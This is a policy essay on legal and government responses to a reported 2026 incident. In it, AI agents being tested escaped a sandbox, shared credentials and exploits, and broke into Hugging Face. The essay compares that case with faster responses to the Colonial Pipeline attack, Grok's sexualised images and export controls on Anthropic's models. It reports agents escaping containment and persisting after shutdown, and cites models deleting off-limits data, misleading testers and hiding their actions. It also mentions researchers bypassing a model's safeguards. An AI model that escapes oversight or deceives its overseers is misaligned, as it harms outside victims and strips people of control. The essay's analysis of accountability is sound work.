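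### The law of the horse

Lawyers had much the same argument about the internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that there was little point in having such a subject. His title came from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts decide many cases about horse sales, races and kicks, but a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand the law of injuries. Easterbrook wanted lawyers to study general rules and then apply them to computer networks, as they would to horses. He admitted that he knew little about computer networks and expected what he did know to be out of date in five years, if not five months.

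However, Easterbrook also saw problems with the general rules. He complained that courts had still not settled when a researcher may photocopy an article, and he wanted lawmakers to resolve such basic questions before writing rules for computers. His argument about illegal copying applies almost directly to hacking. If computers make illegal copying cheaper, he argued, the government may need more prosecutors, but the lower cost is no reason to change what the law forbids.

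That is sound advice about criminals who hack with AI agents. It works less well for agents that escape from a test, because hacking laws depend on intention, and a company can now carry out an intrusion that nobody in it intended. Easterbrook also relied heavily on private bargains, which suit copying better than hacking because an author and a reader can agree on a price for a copy. Hugging Face did try to negotiate with OpenAI afterwards, but no company can bargain in advance with every developer whose agents might break in.

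His argument still has followers, but they draw different conclusions from it. Dickinson uses a similar argument to call for fewer new laws, while Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, uses it to call for stronger enforcement of existing laws. According to Princeton CITP's *Paris AI Action Summit 2025*, Kshirsagar objected to the "false notion that new tech needs new regs" when a journalist compared European regulators to people on horseback trying to fit seatbelts to a passing Lamborghini.

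Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, gave the best-known reply to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He summed up the judge's message to internet lawyers as "Go home", but he thought they should stay because studying the internet could teach them something about law in general. A state can forbid people to copy a song, and a record company can sell it in a format that makes copying nearly impossible. Software can therefore control behaviour as effectively as a statute, and the people who write it are in effect regulators. Lessig also thought the internet exposed existing ambiguities in the law.

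Both points apply to the break-ins of 2026. The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, so the sandbox, the filters and the monitoring are almost the only rules that restrain it directly. OpenAI's staff set those rules and relaxed some of them for the test. The break-ins also expose an ambiguity about whether hacking statutes cover an intrusion with no person behind it, which nobody needed to resolve when there was a person behind every intrusion.

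*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) takes a middle position on what makes a technology legally exceptional. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, writes about robots and software that solve problems in ways their makers did not plan. He considers a technology exceptional if lawmakers must systematically change laws or legal institutions to preserve an existing balance of values, or to replace it where necessary. He thinks it is too lenient to count any technology that has a few laws of its own, and too strict to count only those that no existing legal system could govern, as some early internet theorists claimed about cyberspace. He gives railways and radio as candidates. Courts had the idea of negligence before trains, but railway accidents helped make it the usual measure of liability. Radio led the United States to create a new federal commission in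 the 1920s.

### Applying Calo's test to autonomous hacking

The existing balance in American and British hacking laws is to punish deliberate break-ins and excuse accidental ones. This was a reasonable compromise when an accident usually meant opening the wrong file, because victims lost little and ordinary users did not have to worry about prison. Now a careless test can end with stolen credentials and compromised servers at another company, so the same rule leaves victims with much less protection.

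Calo predicted this fairly well. He warned of "a barrage of activity that would be illegal" if people did it, which is close to what Ohm told senators eleven years later. He suggested a new minor offence for deploying a technology capable of a specific harm, if that harm then happens. He also thought courts might have to rely less on whether a defendant could foresee an injury, and that the United States might need a federal robotics commission. The Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA to investigate drivers' claims that faulty software was making their Toyotas speed up.

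The table applies his test to the main areas of law that the break-ins involve.

| Area of law | What it assumes | How an escaped agent affects this | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking offences | A person intends each intrusion | Possibly nobody intended it | An offence of reckless release |
| Corporate crime | A guilty company has a guilty employee | There may be no such employee | The same offence would do |
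| Rules for AI products | The danger to the public begins at release | The danger begins during testing | Duties that cover internal use |
| Negligence | A careful company can foresee the general kind of harm | Very little, since developers test models for hacking | Perhaps a rule about shared control |
| Consumer protection | Companies may mislead the public about what they do | Not at all | None |

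Calo gives the example of an English case from 1863, in which a barrel fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court presumed that the warehouse owner had been careless, because barrels do not normally fall out of well-run warehouses. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". This presumption would help the victims of AI agents a great deal, because the company, which has all the records, would have to explain what went wrong. But the victim must first show that the defendant had exclusive control of what caused the injury. OpenAI ran its test itself, so Hugging Face could at least try this argument. The victims of Anthropic's models would have more trouble, because an outside evaluator had left the internet connection open and the two firms could blame each other.

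By Calo's standard, autonomous hacking is only partly exceptional. A new offence and a set of duties for internal testing would close most of the gaps in the law, while negligence and consumer protection law could stay much as they are. That is less than the systematic change he had in mind. But he also thought it made sense to treat a technology separately when it upsets the same assumption in several areas of law, and autonomous hacking does this. Hacking law, corporate criminal law and product rules all rest on some version of the assumption that a company affects outsiders only when one of its people decides to act. The case for separate treatment would be even stronger if an agent had injured someone, since Calo was mainly concerned with machines that can do physical harm, and courts are quicker to hold somebody responsible for that kind of harm.

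None of this supports leniency. Every change in the table would make AI companies answerable for more than they are now.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Calo wrote of "emergence" rather than "autonomy" because "autonomy" suggests that a robot decides to act, and he saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of his day had anything like intent. People had similar arguments in 2026 over the word "rogue". According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), it is convenient for AI companies that their models are now said to "escape" like prisoners and "hallucinate" where other software malfunctions. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American. The agents had pursued the goal OpenAI gave them, but much further than its researchers intended.

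Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, make the most ambitious version of the complaint in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026). People use "AI" for chatbots, programs that detect breast cancer, data centres and machines that do not exist yet. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that using one word for all of these makes AI look like a single new entity whose risks go beyond any existing law, which makes it easier to justify "liability waivers, and deferred accountability" for the companies. In their account, talk of rogue agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable behaviour, when people should have examined them as familiar problems of cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility.

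This is a fair description of many headlines but a poor one of what investigators did, since Alabama, the FTC and California all used general statutes. Luccioni and LaCroix also play down the drama too much. In a footnote on the incident, they write that OpenAI's agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets hosted on Hugging Face", which makes a break-in with stolen credentials sound like routine access.

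Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that if "AI" does not refer to one class of technologies, policies meant to govern it will necessarily fail. This seems too strong. "Medicine" covers aspirin, vaccines and gene therapy, and governments regulate medicines reasonably well by dividing them into types. Their criticism of particular definitions is more convincing. Biden's reporting rules applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold they think was outdated almost immediately, and one of Anthropic's break-ins involved a model that was not at the frontier. They would apply existing law to AI companies first, then add narrow statutes for particular uses, such as the British law against models that generate child sexual abuse images.

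A more practical worry is that the language could affect a court case. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved risk building the company's defence for it. Stephanie Nguyen and Erie Meyer are both former chief technologists of federal consumer protection agencies, and Kshirsagar is one of their co-authors. A company accused of negligence wants the court to believe that the event was new and that nobody could have expected it, which is roughly what "rogue" implies. They recommend starting with what managers decided, and use OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct 64 days of decisions:

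- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent posting on a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Nobody shut anything down.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. About 1,200 agents had been using an internal software store called Artifactory to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials and ways of exploiting flaws. Staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
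- On 5 July, another alarm revealed that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July, 700 agents from the test took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. It shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and running them on 25 July, and found a last copy still active on 29 July.

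The most damaging item in the list is the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, which people made, not agents. Nothing in the list shows that an employee knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, so it does not establish the intent required for a hacking charge. In a negligence claim, however, the events of those few days could be more useful to a court than any theory of machine autonomy.

Nguyen and colleagues overstate their case when they write that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, because their own chronology contains some. OpenAI's repairs in early July did not stop the agents, and the company took nine days to find the last active copy after confirming that it was responsible. These failures may only show that OpenAI controlled the agents badly. Outsiders cannot tell, because METR and Redwood did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

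It is not clear that many investigators have made the mistake of blaming the AI rather than the people responsible for it. Hawley's hearing had "Rogue AI" in its title, and Lieu said that powerful systems "can go rogue", but both men wanted to make the companies more accountable. Alabama has subpoenaed the names of the people who ran the test, and California alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. OpenAI was franker in July than its critics sometimes suggest. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, it said that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", which was plainly a decision by people. But it also said it expected such incidents "to become more commonplace", as if they were outside its control.

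### Hype and the choice of remedy

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, is more concerned about legislators than investigators. Writing eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, she argued that the company's apology doubled as an advertisement, since it described a product so capable that it had hacked a real company by accident. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Even its help for the victim, Hugging Face, promoted the product, because Hugging Face joined a programme that gave it access to OpenAI's models for defence. Klonick calls OpenAI's account "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims without question, though she does not think OpenAI staged the attack.

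Klonick thinks the problem was that a company disabled its own safeguards and set up its sandbox badly, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. If legislators instead believe the problem is an overpowering machine, they will want a switch to turn it off. She would require incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal hacking tests and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a bad remedy is hard to undo once companies and officials have built routines around it, as happened with cookie notices on websites.

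The text of the AI Kill Switch Act supports her criticism surprisingly well. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have covered an escape like OpenAI's. She notes that the bill would also make companies report incidents, which comes first on her own list, but she criticizes only the switch. Her remark that "someone left the door open" is too simple, though, because according to OpenAI, the agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about.

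Klonick's proposals show that opposing special leniency for AI doesn't require opposing special rules for it. She rejects both hype and leniency, but nearly everything she recommends is a new rule for AI companies.

### What engineers do not know how to prevent

Klonick describes AI developers as ordinary firms that cut corners. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) wrote that people in the industry had long expected such an incident and that even the best engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". AI agents tend to find unintended ways of meeting their goals. Some have deleted off-limits data, renamed files to mislead their testers, and hidden what they had done.

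Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from behaving like this "and they still can't do it". Similar behaviour had appeared in models from several companies, which makes it harder to blame on one badly run laboratory.

If Toner and Hobbhahn are right, ordinary security duties may not be enough. Those duties usually require a company to take the precautions a competent company would take. A developer could take every known precaution and still lose control of its agents. A court would then find that it had not been negligent, and the victim would bear the loss.

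Nobody knows how to train an agent that never cheats, but keeping a cheating agent off the internet is a more familiar engineering problem, and in the extreme case somebody can physically disconnect the machine. Strict isolation makes tests slower and less realistic, and a capable model may find a way out that no human has thought of. Still, OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June, or left it off on 7 July, without a scientific breakthrough. Ordinary care might well have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Toner's argument will become stronger as models become more capable.

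General law can also hold people liable for dangers that care cannot remove. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), Britain's highest court made a mill owner pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, even though he had not personally been careless. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives, but they have mostly limited it to physical hazards, so it may not extend to testing software. The principle is still an argument against leniency, because being unable to prevent a danger does not excuse someone from paying for the damage.

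Toner would start by having developers run their pre-release tests on their best internal models too, perhaps every three months. Later, she suggests, governments could borrow from other industries by copying the examiners who work inside large banks or the containment levels used in biological laboratories. These rules would be new for AI, but they would treat its developers much as governments already treat firms that handle germs, toxic chemicals or billions of dollars.

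She also wrote that no existing policy for frontier models would have required anyone to tell the government about the intrusion. That seems right for the United States but not for Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable under the EU's act, though future ones may not be, and notes that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The lack of a general reporting duty is the best practical argument for special rules, because general law can make a company pay for harm but seldom requires it to report a near miss.

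Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants few new rules even though his company was the victim. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September that he thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient to govern AI. But in a television interview on 2 August, he had called for mandatory disclosure of AI-driven attacks. He also said in the interview that holding back advanced models would not solve the problem because "these problems happened on unreleased models" (Benzinga, *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks*, 2026). The New York Sun described him as ambivalent about giving Homeland Security the power to shut models down.

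These views are consistent if Delangue means that the law already forbids the attacks and that officials mainly lack information. A single disclosure rule would have done more about Google's hacks than any of the larger bills. He is probably too confident about criminal law, because intent is hard to prove. He also has a commercial interest, because Hugging Face distributes other developers' models and would be hurt by rules that restricted their release.

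### Whether exceptionalism slowed governments down

Officials who believe that AI needs its own law may leave existing law unused while they wait. There is little sign of this among American enforcers, who used consumer protection law without waiting for Congress. The wording of the hacking statute explains the lack of public federal charges better than any belief about AI. The evidence of waiting is stronger in Britain, where the prime minister wants international principles for AI before a British bill. Australia's government had chosen to rely on existing law, but it responded no faster because nobody had told it about the breach.

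Blaming models instead of managers could also cause delay, by leading investigators to look for the wrong evidence. This may have happened to a small extent. One of the most detailed outside accounts of the intrusion, by METR and Redwood, is mostly about what the agents did. But state officials asked about people and safeguards from August onwards. If OpenAI withheld as much from California as the state alleges, that delayed the investigation more than the way anyone described the incident. Talk of rogue machines probably affected the remedies proposed in Congress more than the speed of anyone's response.

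The evidence is strongest, at least in Washington, for the idea that officials thought AI too valuable to restrain. Trump and the Speaker of the House both defended self-regulation after the break-ins became public, and Republican leaders cited competition with China. This view helps explain why Congress imposed no new duties, but it explains the investigations less well. Officials sent most of their letters and subpoenas to OpenAI, one of the most valuable AI companies in the world. If economic importance protected companies from scrutiny, officials would have been expected to pursue small firms such as Irregular first.

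The administration was strict about some model releases. Klonick recounts that in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Few industries face such intervention. The administration thus treated AI as exceptional in both senses, because it controlled releases unusually strictly and placed unusual trust in what companies did internally. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, so the government had intervened over the release of a model but had no say in how OpenAI tested it.

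This leniency has no basis in statute. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018. AI companies have no comparable protection for hacking by their agents. The leniency they have received came from particular officials, and a new FTC chairman could end much of it without a vote in Congress. This form of exceptionalism is therefore more a reason for weak political will than a separate cause of delay.

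## When governments have acted fast

Governments have sometimes responded to technology incidents within weeks, and in June 2026 the US government took about a day. An explanation of the slow response to the hacking incidents should also account for these faster cases. If law always lags behind technology, for example, officials should rarely be able to respond quickly under existing laws.

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

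On 7 May 2021 DarkSide, a criminal gang that probably operated from Russia, locked computers at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. Colonial carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attack hit the company's office computers rather than its pumps, but Colonial shut the pipeline as a precaution and took five days to restart it. Drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of filling stations ran out.

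The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. For years it had relied on voluntary guidelines. On 27 May, 20 days after the attack, it ordered the owners of about 100 important pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress had given the TSA the power to issue urgent security orders without first publishing a draft for comment.

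The TSA had little capacity. Federal auditors found that its pipeline security branch had only one employee in 2014. But a short order about reporting takes few people to write. The agency issued a more detailed order in July 2021. Pipeline companies complained that it was too rigid, and the TSA rewrote it a year later.

Congress responded to the same attack more slowly. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on 15 March 2022. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. However, the duty cannot start until CISA issues a final rule that defines who must report and what. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026, five years after the attack.

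These two duties came from the same attack and require much the same thing, but the TSA imposed one in under three weeks, while the other will take at least four years through ordinary rulemaking. Part of the difference is due to scale, since CISA expected its rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations. Most of the rest seems to be due to the ossification that McGarity described.

CIRCIA would have done little about the 2026 break-ins anyway, because it requires victims to do the reporting, and two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusions.

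### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into his social network X. In late 2025, reports emerged that X users were asking it to undress people in photographs, including children, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a campaign group's estimate of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

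Indonesia announced an investigation on 7 January 2026 and blocked Grok three days later. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) explains that the ministry used a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited material off their systems. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Malaysia blocked it at about the same time. Both countries restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

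Britain's communications regulator moved almost as quickly. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases a court can order internet providers to block a site. By 15 January, before any regulator had fined it, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

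The rest of the British case has been slow. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that on 3 February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom could therefore pursue the network where people shared the images but not the company that made the tool. In October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open after that change, nine months into the investigation. Before it can penalise X, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

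The images also led to new law. In January, British ministers said they would bring into force a law, passed in 2025, that makes it an offence to create such images. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. Lawmakers could act this quickly because they were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus and added the ban to it. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce existing ones, such as the Digital Services Act of 2022.

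### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either version. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both versions off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

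The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

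The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the government's own testers could check the claim. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

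The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send these letters immediately and in private. Its power to do so comes from regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials had previously used that power to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, according to Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

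The order's legal basis is doubtful. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of technology. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, but its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

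The government may have acted quickly partly because the company was Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a quarrel over how the military could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control comparable models from other developers. The export bureau was not acting quickly on everything, either. As of July, it had added no names to its main blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

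### Comparing the fast cases

| Case | Trigger | First binding act | Interval | Law used | Age of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | Ransomware attack, 7 May 2021 | TSA order to report incidents, 27 May | 20 days | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, 2001 | 19 years |
| Grok in Indonesia | Reports of sexualised images around the new year | Block on access, 10 January 2026 | About two weeks | Ministerial regulation, 2020 | 5 years |
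| Grok in Britain | The same reports | Formal investigation, 12 January 2026 | About two weeks | Online Safety Act, 2023 | 2 years |
| Anthropic's models | Amazon's report, around 11 June 2026 | Licence requirement, 12 June | About 1 day | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | 7 years |

Officials used existing law every time, which is unsurprising because a legislature is unlikely to pass a statute in two weeks. Still, these cases rule out the strong form of the argument that outdated law makes governments slow. A 2001 law was sufficient for the response to a ransomware attack in 2021, and the Commerce Department applied a 2018 law to a product that was three days old.

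Speed alone does not distinguish these cases from the hacking incidents. Alabama took 30 days to issue its subpoena, not much longer than the TSA took to act. But the subpoena asked OpenAI for documents, while the TSA, Indonesia and the Commerce Department told companies to change what they were doing. Ofcom's investigation is closer to Alabama's subpoena. The next table compares the circumstances.

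| | Colonial Pipeline | Grok | Anthropic's models | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Drivers without fuel | Women and children | None | One company, with modest losses |
| Hostile or foreign culprit | A foreign criminal gang | Users, with an American company's tool | None, though officials feared foreign hackers | None |
| Ready legal power | Yes | Yes, though not over xAI in Britain | Yes, but of doubtful scope | To investigate and sue, but not clearly to stop a test |
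| Responsible regulator | TSA | Communications regulators | Export control bureau | None for AI testing |
| Public anger | Strong | Strong | Little before the order | Mostly among experts and politicians at first |

In all the fast cases, an official body had a power it could use by itself, without first persuading a judge or proving that anyone had broken the law. Ofcom could also open an investigation by itself, but it has to prove a breach before it can fine X, and its case slowed down at that stage. Other explanations fit only some of the fast cases. Visible victims and public anger probably explain much of the speed over Grok and the pipeline, but the quickest action was over the flaw in Fable 5, which nobody is known to have been harmed by. Only the pipeline attack came from a hostile foreigner.

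Another difference is that the danger was still present when officials acted. Other pipelines could have been the next target, new images were appearing on X, and the public was using Fable 5. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion eight days after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems, and it stopped running its research models four days after the disclosure, so an emergency order would have had little left to stop. Officials could still have wanted to halt similar tests at other companies, but the attorneys general could only ask OpenAI to pause its own.

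The Commerce Department could have tried to use its export power again. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar letter could have kept foreign staff at OpenAI away from the research prototype. That would have disrupted the tests without making the sandbox any safer, but it would have given the government bargaining power. After the June episode, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". If officials who were willing to stretch export law in June did not try it in July, a lack of legal power does not fully excuse their inaction. The government seems to have worried more about what customers could do with a model than about what a developer did with it internally.

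These comparisons support only modest conclusions, because there are just three cases, all chosen because they were fast, and several possible causes changed together in each. Having the power to act also does not guarantee speed. American aviation regulators could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after a crash killed 189 people in October 2018, but they ordered only changes to pilots' instructions and let it keep flying until a second crash the following March. The Anthropic case is especially hard to interpret because outsiders can't tell how much of the government's haste came from fear of the model and how much from dislike of the company.

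### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier said the same hack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese model had been behind it. This is plausible, since Republican leaders were already describing AI as a race with China.

Part of the difference would be legal rather than political. A 2015 executive order lets the Treasury freeze, without a trial, the assets of foreigners involved in serious hacking, and a 2019 order lets the government restrict technology from foreign adversaries. The government could not use either order against OpenAI, so even a president who wanted to punish the American and the Chinese company equally would find it easier to punish the Chinese one.

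Two hacking campaigns linked to the Chinese state suggest that alarm does not always bring quick consequences. In late September 2024 the press reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into American telecommunications companies. The US Treasury first imposed sanctions on a Chinese company over those intrusions on 17 January 2025, nearly four months later and about as long as California took to sue OpenAI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organisations. A House committee heard from the company the next month, but no international crisis followed.

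Neither case quite matches the one Schneier imagined. Governments expect each other to spy, but a Chinese model that escaped from a laboratory would be new. He is probably right that American politicians would have talked about it very differently, but it is less certain that they would have acted much sooner.

### When shocks change policy

The size of a shock does not reliably predict its effect on regulation. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Simon MacDougall, an executive at the business data company ZoomInfo, told a conference in Dublin in June 2026 that it was "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also mattered. MacDougall was introducing a panel, not presenting a study, but the Grok case fits his remark. So does a comment by another speaker, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University,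 that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children".

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run largely independently:

- People come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic.
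- Specialists develop proposals, which may circulate for years before anyone important takes them up.
- Elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups change what politicians will support.

Major policy change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on or the people in power change. He therefore saw an important role for policy entrepreneurs, who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes along.

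The pipeline attack illustrates the model. President Biden signed a long executive order on cybersecurity five days afterwards. He could do so because officials had been drafting it since an earlier Russian hack of government networks. Congress also had proposals for incident reporting, but negotiators left them out of the annual defence bill in December 2021. The reporting law passed only in March 2022, weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made politicians worry about cyberattacks again.

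In the summer of 2026 the three processes did not coincide in Washington. The hacks made the problem visible and there were many proposals, but congressional leaders did not want to legislate before the election. The politics will become more favourable under the new Congress in January 2027, but by then people may have stopped thinking about Hugging Face.

Kingdon's model can be as circular as explanations based on political will, because someone who knows that a law passed can always say the policy window was open. It also concerns new policies, so it does little to explain why governments are slow to use existing law.

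Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw practical advice from similar ideas in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which the British think tank Chatham House published in March, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion. They argue that international agreement on AI may be possible only after a crisis. In their view, whether a crisis leads to lasting change depends on four things: whether people understand it as a shared threat, whether others accept someone's authority to lead, whether procedures exist for turning decisions into action, and whether the main parties' interests are close enough.

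The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The country's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough expertise to coordinate the response, and the government then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Much less changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. Central banks and finance ministries, by contrast, already had the powers and staff to act together in the financial crisis of 2007–08.

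The Hugging Face intrusion would fall short on most of the four conditions. Many people saw it as one company's accident, no American regulator was clearly in charge of AI testing, and members of Congress disagreed over state law. The conditions may be too demanding here, because Wilkinson and colleagues had much larger crises and international agreements in mind, and a national reporting rule needs less agreement than a treaty.

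They recommend that governments prepare before the next crisis by drafting agreements they can adopt quickly, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and deciding which events allow officials to use special powers. Britain's institute is an obvious candidate for such a role, since it has the expertise but cannot order a company to stop. Under Rasser's more detailed plan for the United States, a proposed agency could review an urgent threat within 72 hours and impose a temporary remedy, such as a software fix, closer monitoring or restricted access. It would then have to publish its reasons within 30 days, and courts could review the order.

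Such a body might have spared Anthropic's customers an 18-day shutdown, if the flaw in Fable 5 was as minor as the company says. Whether it would help after another incident like the one at Hugging Face would depend on how Congress defined an emergency. Rasser designed his plan mainly for models that companies have released or are about to release, and OpenAI's research prototype was neither. An emergency power would need to cover internal tests as well, and somebody would have to tell the agency that a test had gone wrong.
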